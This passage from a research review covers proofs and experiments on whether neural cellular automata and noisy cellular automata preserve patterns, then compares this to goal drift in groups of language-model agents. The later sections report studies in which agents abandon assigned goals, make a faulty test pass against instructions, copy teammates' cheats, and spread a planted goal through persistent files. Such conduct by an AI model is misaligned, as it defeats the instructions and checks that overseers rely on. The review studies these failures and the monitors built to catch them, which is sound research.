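Every result so far comes from a finite number of runs, whereas a mathematical proof could cover all starting states in a region and all later steps. No work examined here gives such a proof for a trained NCA that maintains a picture, although proofs exist for related systems.

One way to show that a fixed point is stable is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system runs and can't fall below some limit. *From Neuron to Neural Networks dynamics* explains that a fixed point is stable if such a function never increases near it, and attracts nearby states if the function strictly decreases. This method doesn't require following every path separately.

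The Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, is a standard example, which *Stabilization Learning* (2026) uses to show how a system can be stable by design. Its units have values $s_i$ of −1 or 1, and update one at a time. If the weights $w_{ij}$ between units are symmetric and no unit acts on itself, the network has the energy

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}s_i s_j$$

Each unit takes the sign of its total input, $h_i = \sum_j w_{ij}s_j$. If it changes from $s_i$ to $s_i'$, the energy changes by $-(s_i' - s_i)h_i$, which is never positive. The network has finitely many states, so it must settle.

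A trained NCA generally lacks this symmetry, because one cell can affect its neighbour differently from how the neighbour affects it. The oscillating geckos also rule out the simplest kind of proof, which uses a function that falls at every step. A pattern that cycles returns to an earlier state, so the function would have to return to its earlier value. For such a pattern, the function would have to measure distance from the whole cycle instead of from a single state.

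#### Contraction bounds

Another approach is to prove that the rule brings any two states closer together:

$$\lVert F(x)-F(y)\rVert \le K\lVert x-y\rVert, \qquad K<1$$

The smallest such $K$ is the rule's Lipschitz constant. If it is below 1 everywhere, there is exactly one fixed point, and every starting state converges to it. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) builds this property into networks that, like NCAs, apply the same convolutions repeatedly. The constant for a sequence of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so rescaling the weights can keep the whole network's constant below 1.

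*Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) does something similar for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that updates a memory as it receives new inputs. Two copies of a standard GRU that start with different memories may never converge, even if they receive the same inputs. Copies of the paper's "Contracting GRU" are guaranteed to converge, whatever their starting memories and shared inputs. In the paper's tests, the condition for contraction held at every time step.

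A picture-growing NCA with a living mask can't be contractive everywhere. The empty grid is a fixed point, so if the rule brought all states together, every picture would eventually fade to an empty grid. The mask's sharp threshold also breaks contraction, since two almost identical grids on either side of the threshold can be very different one step later. The related networks avoid the first problem because they keep receiving an input, which can determine a different final state for each task. Contraction may therefore suit an NCA that solves mazes or classifies digits better than one that grows a picture from a seed.

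An upper limit on the update network's Lipschitz constant is not enough to prove that the complete update is a contraction. *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* calculates such a limit, $L$, by multiplying the largest amplification factors of the network's layers. The average limit was lower for mixtures of rules than for single rules, which the paper suggests may be why mixtures recover better. But a cell adds the network's output to its old state, so the resulting limit for the complete update is $1+L$. Proving contraction requires a limit below 1, and $1+L$ is always at least 1.

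A more realistic proof would cover only a region around the finished pattern. It would have to show that every state in the region has an acceptable picture and that the rule never takes the grid out of the region. The grid could still oscillate inside the region forever. With random updates, the proof would have to hold for every possible update mask. This is difficult because even a small lizard has about 8,000 numbers in its living cells.

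#### Rules with two states

Proving that a pattern lasts is easier when cells have only a few possible states. *GOL in GOL in HOL* (2025) used about 9,500 lines of computer-checked proof to verify circuits in Conway's Game of Life, including one that runs the Game of Life inside itself. People designed those circuits, but learned rules, such as the logic-gate automata of Miotti and colleagues, can also be checked exactly. If a deterministic grid returns exactly to an earlier state, it will repeat the same sequence forever, so a finite run that reaches such a repeat can prove that a pattern lasts from a particular start, as long as nothing disturbs it.

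Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, come closer to a general guarantee. They trained continuous NCAs to remember one bit, which the grid stores as a majority of −1s or 1s. They then ran each trained rule on all 512 possible 3 × 3 blocks of −1s and 1s and recorded the sign of each result, which turned the neural network into a complete lookup table.

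With such a table, one can check exactly whether the rule is monotonic, meaning that changing an input from −1 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to −1. A theorem by Andrei Toom applies to monotonic rules that eventually erase every finite island of errors, whichever of the two values is correct. If all cells update together, such a rule preserves the bit under sufficiently weak noise for a time that grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

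Of 1,000 trained rules, 37 worked as robust memories, and 31 of those were monotonic. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the other six were robust without being monotonic. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because 994 of the 1,000 rules were monotonic and most of them failed. Pajouheshgar and colleagues also prove robustness for a family of majority-vote rules, but none of the 37 robust rules belongs to it.

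## Whether local rules can preserve a pattern indefinitely under noise

Proving that a pattern lasts is harder when cells can update incorrectly. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the early 1960s in a much simpler setting than an NCA. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1 and follows a local rule, but at every step it has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of taking a random value instead. The grid starts with all 0s or all 1s, and it preserves this one bit of information as long as most cells still hold the starting value.

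### Every finite grid eventually forgets

In a finite grid of $n$ cells, all the cells can err in the same step with probability $\varepsilon^n$, leaving a completely random grid with no trace of its start. Because this probability is above zero, the event will eventually happen under any rule. For a 10 × 10 grid with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the average wait is about $10^{130}$ steps. This is only an upper limit, since most rules lose the bit much sooner through ordinary errors.

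Mathematicians call an automaton ergodic if the probabilities of its possible states approach the same values whatever state it starts in. Any finite grid is ergodic if errors can put any cell into any state, so all trace of its starting pattern is eventually lost. The useful question is therefore how the time to failure grows with grid size.

Gács's *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* explains why infinite grids help answer this question. Suppose that after 1,000 steps, a cell in an infinite grid retains almost no information about the starting pattern. In that time, information can reach it only from cells up to 1,000 places away. In a finite grid more than about 2,000 cells wide, the cell therefore goes through the same process and loses the information just as fast, so enlarging the grid further doesn't help. For memory to keep improving with grid size, the rule must be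 able to preserve information indefinitely on an infinite grid.

Many rules fall far short of preserving a pattern indefinitely. *Positive-rate PCA and IPS with stationary Bernoulli measures are rapidly forgetful* (Marcovici and Taati, 2026) considers noisy automata that have a long-run state in which every cell's value is independent of the others. It proves that the time a region takes to forget its initial pattern grows only with the logarithm of its width, so doubling the width adds a roughly fixed number of steps.

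### Toom's rule

Andrei Toom proved that a simple two-dimensional rule preserves information about the initial state indefinitely if the noise is weak enough. At each step, a cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. According to *Squeezing codes* (Lake and Ro, 2025), other researchers introduced the rule in 1969, and Toom's proof came in 1974.

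Suppose that errors have produced a 3 × 3 island of 1s in a sea of 0s, and that no further errors occur. With north at the top, the island changes as follows:

$$\begin{matrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{matrix}\;\to\;\begin{matrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{matrix}\;\to\;\begin{matrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{matrix}\;\to\;\begin{matrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&1&0\end{matrix}\;\to\;\begin{matrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&0&0\end{matrix}\;\to\;\begin{matrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{matrix}$$

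The cell in the northeast corner has 0s to its north and east, so it changes to 0. Every other cell in the island has a 1 to its north or east and keeps its value. That exposes two more cells, which change at the next step. The 0s just west of the island have a 1 to the east but a 0 to the north, so the island can't spread west. Similarly, it can't spread south. An island of $n \times n$ cells disappears in $2n-1$ steps.

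An irregular island of 1s can gain cells at first, because a 0 with 1s to its north and east becomes a 1. But it stays inside a right-angled triangle drawn around it with the right angle in the south-west. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, points out that each step moves the triangle's sloping side inward by one diagonal row. Islands of any shape therefore disappear in a time proportional to their size. The vote treats both values alike, so islands of 0s surrounded by 1s disappear in the same way.

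Toom's theorem extends this to noise that never stops. If an infinite grid starts with all 0s and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the probability that any given cell holds a 1 stays below a fixed limit at every later step, and this limit approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does. Most cells therefore stay correct indefinitely, although some are wrong at every step. The errors may favour one value and need not be independent, provided that for any $k$ chosen places and times, the probability of errors at all of them is at most $\varepsilon^k$.

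*Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours* (2022) proves that the rule tolerates at least 2.8 errors per million updates when the errors always produce the same value. Simulations cited by Gács suggest that the rule can withstand an error rate of about 6 per cent, some 20,000 times as high.

### Why voting among all neighbours fails

If each cell takes the majority value among itself and its four nearest neighbours, a square island never shrinks without noise, because each corner cell has two neighbours on its side and wins the vote by three to two. Random errors wear the corners away if they are equally likely to produce either value. An island $n$ cells wide then disappears in about $n^2$ steps, with its boundary retreating at a speed of roughly $1/n$.

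Errors that favour the island's value push the boundary outward at a constant speed. If that speed is 0.01 cells per step, islands wider than about 100 cells grow instead of shrinking. Such an island will eventually arise by chance in a large grid and take it over. Under Toom's rule, islands shrink at a constant speed whatever their size, and a slight bias in the errors only slows the shrinking. Gács notes that nobody knows whether voting among all neighbours preserves the bit when the noise is unbiased.

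Pajouheshgar and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast for rules in which all cells update together, each taking the majority vote of a chosen set of cells in its 3 × 3 block. Such a rule preserves a bit under weak noise, biased or not, if and only if rotating the set of voting cells by 180 degrees changes it.

Rotating the picture 180 degrees and swapping the two values leaves a straight boundary between 1s on the left and 0s on the right unchanged. If the arrangement of voting cells is also unchanged by the rotation, the rule can't move the boundary right without also moving it left. The boundary therefore stays where it is, and an island can shrink only because of its corners and curves.

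Tests on small grids alone can make a bad memory look like a good one. *Brownian ratchets and pumps universally simulate many-body active dynamics* (2026) describes simulations of Toom's rule with added disturbances, some of which ruin the memory. When the memory is good, its lifetime should grow exponentially with the width of the grid. When it is bad, the lifetime also grows exponentially at first, but beyond a critical width it falls and levels off. A plausible reason is that small grids have no room for the large islands that ruin the memory.

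For Toom's rule itself, the original proof showed only that the lifetime grows at least in proportion to the width. A later proof by Piotr Berman and Janos Simon made the growth exponential. Pajouheshgar and colleagues measured something similar in a five-cell vote with cells updating at random times. The probability that the majority flips within $5L$ steps, on a grid $L$ cells wide, was roughly

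$$\left(\frac{p}{p_c}\right)^{1.3L}$$

where $p$ is the noise level and the threshold $p_c$ is about 26 per cent for unbiased noise. At a tenth of the threshold, each extra cell of width divides the probability of failure by about 20. If the errors always favour the same value, the threshold drops to about 4 per cent.

### Newer rules, including learned ones

For decades, nearly all the simple rules known to preserve a bit in this way resembled Toom's. Lake and Ro found a family that works differently. In one version, 0s spread north and south in one step, and 1s spread east and west in the next. An island of 0s therefore becomes taller and narrower. A 10 × 10 island is 18 cells tall and 2 wide after four rounds and disappears in the fifth. An island of 1s becomes wider and flatter until it disappears too. Toom's theorem guarantees that these rules preserve a bit under weak noise when all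 cells update together.

Training can also find such memories. Pajouheshgar and colleagues trained 1,000 NCAs, each with one channel and no hidden channels, and 37 became robust memories. The training rollouts lasted only 1 to 8 steps, but they started from a sample pool seeded with large patches of wrong cells. Waiting for noise to produce patches that large would have taken much longer. Up to 5 per cent of the cells also erred at each step, with a different bias in each rollout.

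As with pictures, rules trained on short rollouts can preserve a memory for longer than those rollouts, but some fail. Most of the failed rules behaved much like votes among symmetrically placed neighbours, which can handle small errors but can't shrink large islands of errors fast enough.

Whether a rule preserves a bit can depend on when its cells update. In simulations by Lake and Ro, three of their four types of rule still preserved the bit when cells updated at random times, but the fourth became disordered even without noise. All 37 learned rules also preserved the bit with random updates. Pajouheshgar and colleagues altered some rules so that they preserved the bit only when updates were random. They know of no simple condition that guarantees a memory with random updates, although Lawrence Gray proved in 1999 that Toom's rule is a memory when updated this way.

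Local error correction also has a practical use in quantum computers, where simple processors next to the stored information correct its errors. *Local decoder for the toric code via signal exchange* (2026) assumes, as is usual in that field, that these processors work without error, whereas noise can affect every part of the automata discussed here.

### The one-dimensional case

In a single row of cells, an island of errors has two ends and no corners. A cell at one end has 1s on one side and 0s on the other, so the values around it don't show which is the error. If each cell takes the majority value of itself and its two neighbours, noise makes the ends move at random. The island will eventually disappear, but the average time this takes is infinite, and other islands form in the meantime.

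Gray (1982) proved in *The Positive Rates Problem for Attractive Nearest Neighbor Spin Systems* that a broad class of noisy one-dimensional systems has only one long-run distribution of states. Cells in these systems respond only to their nearest neighbours and tend either to agree with them or to disagree. Results like this supported the positive rates conjecture, which holds that every one-dimensional automaton with a local rule eventually loses all information about its starting pattern if noise gives every possible change in a cell's state a positive probability.

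Gács refuted the conjecture in 1986, using an idea that Georgii Kurdyumov had outlined in 1978. Gács later published a longer version of the proof that also covers cells without a shared clock. In his construction, cells form blocks called colonies. Each colony simulates one cell of a larger automaton, whose cells form colonies of their own, and so on without end.

A colony can repair a small cluster of errors by itself. The simulated cell is damaged only if two clusters occur close together, which is much less likely. If the probability of damage is $10^{-3}$ at one level, it is roughly $10^{-6}$ at the next and $10^{-12}$ at the one after. A cell at the end of an island lacks information about distant cells, and the larger colonies supply it.

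The colonies exist only as patterns in the cells' states, so errors can damage the repair system itself. According to *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021), one of the main difficulties is that a long series of errors can produce something that looks like a valid part of the structure.

Mathematicians treat the conjecture as refuted, but Gács's construction is hard to use. Gray wrote a reader's guide to it, and Lake and Ro report that even running it on a computer has proved too daunting. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) overstates the result by describing the automaton as stable against any amount of noise. The theorem requires weak noise, and every automaton loses the information it stores when the noise is strong enough. Gács wrote in 2023 that the challenge to find simpler examples was "still standing".

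The conjecture may still be true for simple systems. Głuchowski and Menz (2025), in *Ergodicity Criterion for One-Sided, One-Dimensional IPS with a Long-Lived State*, study two-state cells that respond only to themselves and one neighbour, and update at random times. They prove that these systems forget their initial state in nearly all the cases that remained open. The exceptions are noisy versions of the East model, in which a cell can change only while the neighbour on its right is a 1. *Ergodicity without monotonicity* (2026) settles some of the remaining cases. *Exact structure and metastability in a probabilistic cellular automaton* (2026) notes that the question is also open for some two-state, two-input rules in which all cells update together.

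A rule that preserves information at one noise level can fail at a lower one. Marsan, Sablik and Törmä (2025), in *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity*, modified Gács's automaton by adding counters that erase each cell's contents at regular intervals. With moderate noise, the counters are out of step, and the automaton can repair the scattered gaps. With very little noise, long stretches of counters synchronise and erase all their cells at once, so information can't cross them and the automaton loses what it stored. One of the learned two-dimensional rules also preserves its bit only when some noise is present.

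### What carries over to neural cellular automata

The argument that every finite grid eventually loses its pattern assumes noise that can put any cell into any state. It doesn't apply to most NCAs, because their only noise is the random update mask, which can't change a pattern whose increments are all zero. It does apply to the smiley face that deteriorated faster under stronger noise if that noise is unbounded, because the noise could then move every cell to any permitted value, and no rule could preserve the face indefinitely.

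The need to remove large errors quickly is more relevant to NCAs, and it suggests better tests. Most repair experiments erase an area of one size and allow a fixed time for recovery. Varying the size of the wound would show whether repair time grows in proportion to the wound's width or faster. Experimenters could also grow the same picture at several resolutions to see whether larger features last longer under noise. The longest runs of finished pictures lasted 60,000 steps but used no noise and only one grid size, so they can't show whether size matters in this way.

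Toom's rule protects only a uniform grid, so it can't store a picture directly. It would remove the eyes of a smiley face like any other island. In 1988, Gács and John Reif overcame this limit with a three-dimensional automaton that repeats each symbol across a plane and applies Toom's rule within that plane. A black-and-white picture of 40 × 40 pixels would need 1,600 such planes. Gács's one-dimensional automaton can even store a different bit in every cell. But both automata are hand-designed and need the stored information in place at the start, whereas an NCA grows its picture from a seed.

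Continuous cell values are a further obstacle. Toom's theorem covers cells with two states, and it already fails for three. Gács describes one-dimensional rules with three ordered states that remove every island in the absence of noise but lose their memory when noise is present. Toom also studied a ring of $L$ cells with continuous values that wrap around at $M$, as angles do at 360 degrees. The cells average their neighbours' values, and the ring stores the number of full turns that the values make around it. This information survives for an expected time of at least about

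$$\frac{e^{cM^3}}{L}$$

for some constant $c$. A continuous rule can thus preserve information for a very long time, but in this case a larger ring makes the guarantee weaker.

The learned one-bit memories avoid the problem because Pajouheshgar and colleagues reduced each trained network to a lookup table for two-valued cells. Toom's theorem can apply to such a table only if the table is monotonic, and it doesn't apply to the continuous network. A table for a picture-growing NCA with 16 channels would need $2^{144}$ entries, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, even if each channel could take only two values.

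## What the results suggest about value drift in groups of agents

Value drift is a gradual change in the aims that an agent or group in effect pursues. A group of agents can share an aim without any member being responsible for keeping it. If each member adjusts only to its neighbours, the group may keep its aim throughout testing and lose it later, as an NCA can lose its pattern. Researchers mostly infer aims from behaviour because they can't measure them directly, as they can a cell's colour.

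Pio‐Lopez and colleagues end their paper on ageing by extending their theory to AI. They suggest that a goal-directed system that has reached its goal may slowly deviate from it, and that a decline in the performance of ChatGPT or similar models could be interpreted as ageing or as a developmental defect. They argue that reaching a goal and maintaining it are different tasks, so engineers who want robust autonomous systems should have the systems learn both.

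The ChatGPT example is weak because a company can retrain or replace the model behind a chatbot, whereas the smiley face lost its eyes while its rule stayed the same. The results with sample pools better support the advice to train for both tasks, whether or not cells decay because they lack a goal.

The comparison also draws on a broader framework. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) argues that every mind is a collective because it consists of parts, and places bodies and brains on a continuum with looser swarms. This is a reason to look for shared principles, but only experiments can show whether cells and AI agents drift in similar ways.

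The experiments so far use agents built on language models. Such an agent repeatedly reads its context, which consists of its instructions and a record of what has happened, and chooses its next action. The model's weights usually stay fixed while the agent works, much like an NCA's rule, and the context changes, much like a cell's state.

### A short test says little about later behaviour

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put a language model in charge of a simulated stock portfolio and instructed it to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In one setting, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary means to that goal, then recognise for itself when to switch back.

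All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, and its only fault was a slight failure to sell old ones. Arike and colleagues thought their test was too short and simple for models of that strength.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, returned to the simulation with newer models. They measured drift at step $t$ as

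$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}}(t) - B_{\text{other}}(t)}{B_{\text{total}}(t)}$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that serve the competing one, and $B_{\text{total}}$ the total budget. A portfolio with 80 per cent in the right stocks and the rest in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Apart from minor fluctuations, every model except GPT-4o mini scored zero for 30 steps, despite messages that urged it towards the other goal.

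Each model had ten runs. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of drifting at each step would get through ten runs of 30 steps without drifting about 5 per cent of the time, yet would almost certainly drift within 1,000 steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes rare failures of this kind in a test where agents manage a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly connected to the context filling up.

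A test can also involve too few agents. In the naming game, two randomly chosen members of a group each pick a word and gain points if the words match. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of groups of many sizes, using choice probabilities taken from four language models. A single Llama agent preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" was higher in larger groups, rising from 63 per cent to 100 per cent.

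The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with a few dozen agents may therefore give the wrong idea of how a large deployment would behave, just as a small grid can make a bad memory look reliable.

### A group creates states that its members have not met alone

An agent with an empty memory is much like an NCA's seed, and testing it in that state can miss what happens once memories form. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play the naming game with ten letters as the words. Each agent remembered its last five interactions and was not told it was in a group. In three of the four models, the whole group agreed on a letter by round 15, where a round is 24 interactions.

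Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even in models whose agents had no measurable preference at the start. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, close to chance. The bias appeared after two failures to match. An agent that had played M and then Q, while its partners played the opposite, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.

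Agents can also inherit another agent's drift. Menon and colleagues recorded a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini abandoned its goal, then had other models continue from it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both reliable when starting fresh, moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to it. However, most models recovered well from a similar start in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the task.

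The content of the context seems to matter more than its length. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most drift scores were much lower. They suspect that agents imitate patterns of behaviour in their own record, but call the evidence only suggestive.

The most extensive evidence concerns cheating in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, and the instructions forbade writing code specially to pass that test. An honest agent submitted correct code even though it failed the test, or reported the fault, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass.

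Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, an automatic check labelled each entry as accepted or rejected. The figures below come from several experiments, all with the model gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
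| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |

Part of the cheating came from a single sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. That sentence led 30 of 68 agents to cheat without any example to copy. In another experiment, 44 per cent cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and one accepted cheat raised this to 96 per cent. The other agents around an agent therefore make a large difference to its behaviour, but the contrast between 7 and 94 per cent overstates it.

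Not every model follows its teammates. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work. None of these experiments trained agents on records that a group had produced, so they did not test the equivalent of a sample pool.

### Orderly behaviour can still be off-target

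Agents can agree with each other on the wrong thing. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents that chose between two opposed opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent read a list of all the others' opinions and stated its own, with no memory of earlier steps.

Let $m$ be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. For almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

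$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\bigr)$$

where $\beta$ is the pull of the majority and $h$ is the model's own preference. With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time. If 94 per cent of the group hold the second opinion, it chooses the first only about 6 per cent of the time. The majority thus reproduces itself, although every member has a slight preference for the other side.

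The same formula describes a magnet that stays magnetised after the outside field has gone. In a large group, a majority can hold out against the members' preference if $\beta$ is above 1 and

$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\operatorname{arctanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

For $\beta = 2$ the limit is about 0.27. More than 60 per cent of opinion pairs met this condition in Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 per cent in the Gemini model and 30 per cent in the ChatGPT model.

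De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. In one case, 35 such agents permanently changed the opinion of a group of 50. In another, where the group's own preference was stronger, even 225 had no lasting effect. The first group resembles the gecko that healed after damage but came back in the wrong colour, because both settled into a stable state and neither looked disorderly afterwards.

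In this study, "misaligned" means only that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would choose from an even start, even on a question such as cats versus dogs. The agents also see the whole group at once, so these results may not carry over to groups with only local contact. In an NCA or a network, a wrong region borders correct ones and may shrink from its edges, as islands of errors do under Toom's rule.

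Conventions in the naming game are similarly stable, but some are much easier to overturn than others. Ashery and colleagues introduced agents that always used the losing word. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group to convert the rest, depending on the model and the word. One Llama 3.1 convention collapsed without any such agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) estimates the share needed for seven of twelve models, and none of the estimates falls in the human range of 21 to 25 per cent.

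Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that such results cannot be distinguished from a model repeating its training data. If they are right, the experiments show little about how conventions arise spontaneously. A group that settles on an unwanted convention would still be a practical problem, even if the behaviour came from training data.

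### Copying spreads a fault but does not always build on it

In Sinapayen's lineages of fish, small copying errors accumulated because nothing compared a new egg with the first one. Vaid's network experiment is the closest equivalent among AI agents. It had 12 networks of 256 agents, and some of the networks were 16 × 16 grids with wrapped edges. Each agent worked on one problem over five rounds and saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest.

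Cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

However, the planted cheat cannot explain most of the early cases, because only its six neighbours, about 3 per cent of the 191 unplanted agents in each network, could see it at first. Seeing honest teammates fail may be a second cause. In another experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. The gap between 44 and 2 per cent may also partly reflect differences between the problems, because a problem that makes an agent more likely to cheat also makes its neighbours more likely to cheat.

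The spread of cheating did not accumulate from one task to the next, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks received a second problem. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so imperfect copying can evidently remove a fault as well as introduce one.

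Other systems can pass things on more durably. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), an agent with a planted goal persuaded others to adopt it, and they wrote files that preserved it after their contexts were reset. The goal could take over the whole system, but it did not spread to agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. *The Horizon Gap* describes the opposite problem, in which parts of an agent's context can disappear without notice when the agent compresses it to save space.

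These cases show that agents can inherit a goal and can lose part of what they started with. Gradual drift through copying would also require small changes to add up over many handovers, which none of these experiments demonstrates.

### Members of a group can differ

In most of the experiments on AI agents, every agent in a group is a copy of the same model, just as every cell in an NCA follows the same rule, but a real group may mix models, instructions and tools.

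Such differences can help or hurt an agent's ability to keep to its goal. When GPT-4o mini continued a record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, it kept to the goal better than when it continued its own. Claude did worse with GPT-4o mini's record than with its own. Most of these effects were not statistically significant, but they fit the later finding that stronger models can inherit a weaker one's drift. A mixed group might therefore be only as reliable as its weakest members' records, or its stronger members might repair those records.

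A few reliable members may not be enough to prevent cheating if they do nothing. Planted honest agents made up a quarter of Vaid's networks, and cheating still reached 30 per cent when they said nothing, but stayed at 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

### Agents can consult and reason about their goal

Unlike a cell in an NCA, an agent usually has written instructions that state its goal. In Menon and colleagues' tests, models with a reasoning mode generally resisted inherited drift better than those without one, as one would expect if thinking about the instructions helps.

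Yet a written goal does not guarantee that an agent acts on it. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had received the rule against cheating. Several of the trading agents correctly identified their goal and invested new money to match it, but kept old holdings that the goal required them to sell. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that language models drifted towards antisocial play in games where self-interest conflicts with the common good, and that repeating the original instructions often made the drift worse. Reinforcing the traits the model had shown at first worked better.

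The difference between cells and agents changes the problem more than it removes it. An agent can have the target in its context, which no NCA cell does, but the target then competes with everything else in that context.

### Others can intervene from outside

People and supervising programs can correct a group of agents while it works. Supervising AI agents is harder than repairing the smiley face, where the program could compare each cell with the target. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that goal drift builds up gradually through actions that each look plausible, and that a check at the end may come after much wasted effort. Its solution is a separate agent trained to detect and correct drift along the way.

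Intervening early worked much better in Vaid's experiments. With one unlabelled cheat on record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In a separate comparison, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent cheated if the system had already accepted it. The automatic check was itself a form of outside control, and it increased cheating by approving a cheat.

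Supervisors may also be able to monitor a model's internal state. *Drift No More* (2026) analyses 200 conversations, each with ten agents and more than 100 turns. A score for how well the model's internal activity matched a set of references fell from 0.81 to 0.43 on turns where an agent had drifted. In 87 per cent of failures, the score had dropped below 0.55 within two turns of the failure. This is similar to a change in an NCA's hidden channels shortly before the picture deteriorates. However, two turns would give supervisors little time to act.

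### A change in values can be an improvement

The target of an NCA is a picture, and any departure from it counts as an error. Drift is nearly as easy to identify in the trading simulation because every stock serves one goal or the other. In most tasks it is harder to identify. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent fixing a login fault, which may reasonably update a related security library but has drifted if it starts to optimise unrelated database queries. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes telling acceptable adaptation from drift as an unsolved problem.

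In Menon and colleagues' emergency room scenario, the agent had instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while other messages and the deaths of critical patients put pressure on it to treat the most severe cases first. The study counted an agent that gave in to this pressure as having drifted, though many people would say that its values had improved.

Discussion is also a difficulty because one of its purposes is to change minds. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave ten agents firm positions for or against electric car subsidies and surveyed them over 20 rounds. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side in all five models tested. With discussion, all the gpt-4.1 agents still stayed on their side, but only 60 per cent of the claude-opus-5 agents did.

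The researchers call this alignment drift, and the comparison with silent agents supports their conclusion that interaction caused it. The comparison does not show that the agents that changed sides were wrong to do so. Agents can also shift position without changing sides. For example, gpt-4.1's supporters of subsidies moved from 0.67 to 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1.

An agent can also fail by keeping a goal after it should have changed. In another test by Menon and colleagues, the instructions changed halfway from maximising profit to minimising emissions, and the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also be harder to correct. A pool-trained NCA has the same property by design, since it restores its old picture even when that picture is no longer wanted.

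Whether the conventions in these experiments are values is also debatable. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) counts a convention as a norm only if it could have turned out differently. If every large group of agents running a given model settles on the same word, the paper classifies the result as "social scaffolding" instead.

### Which lessons survive

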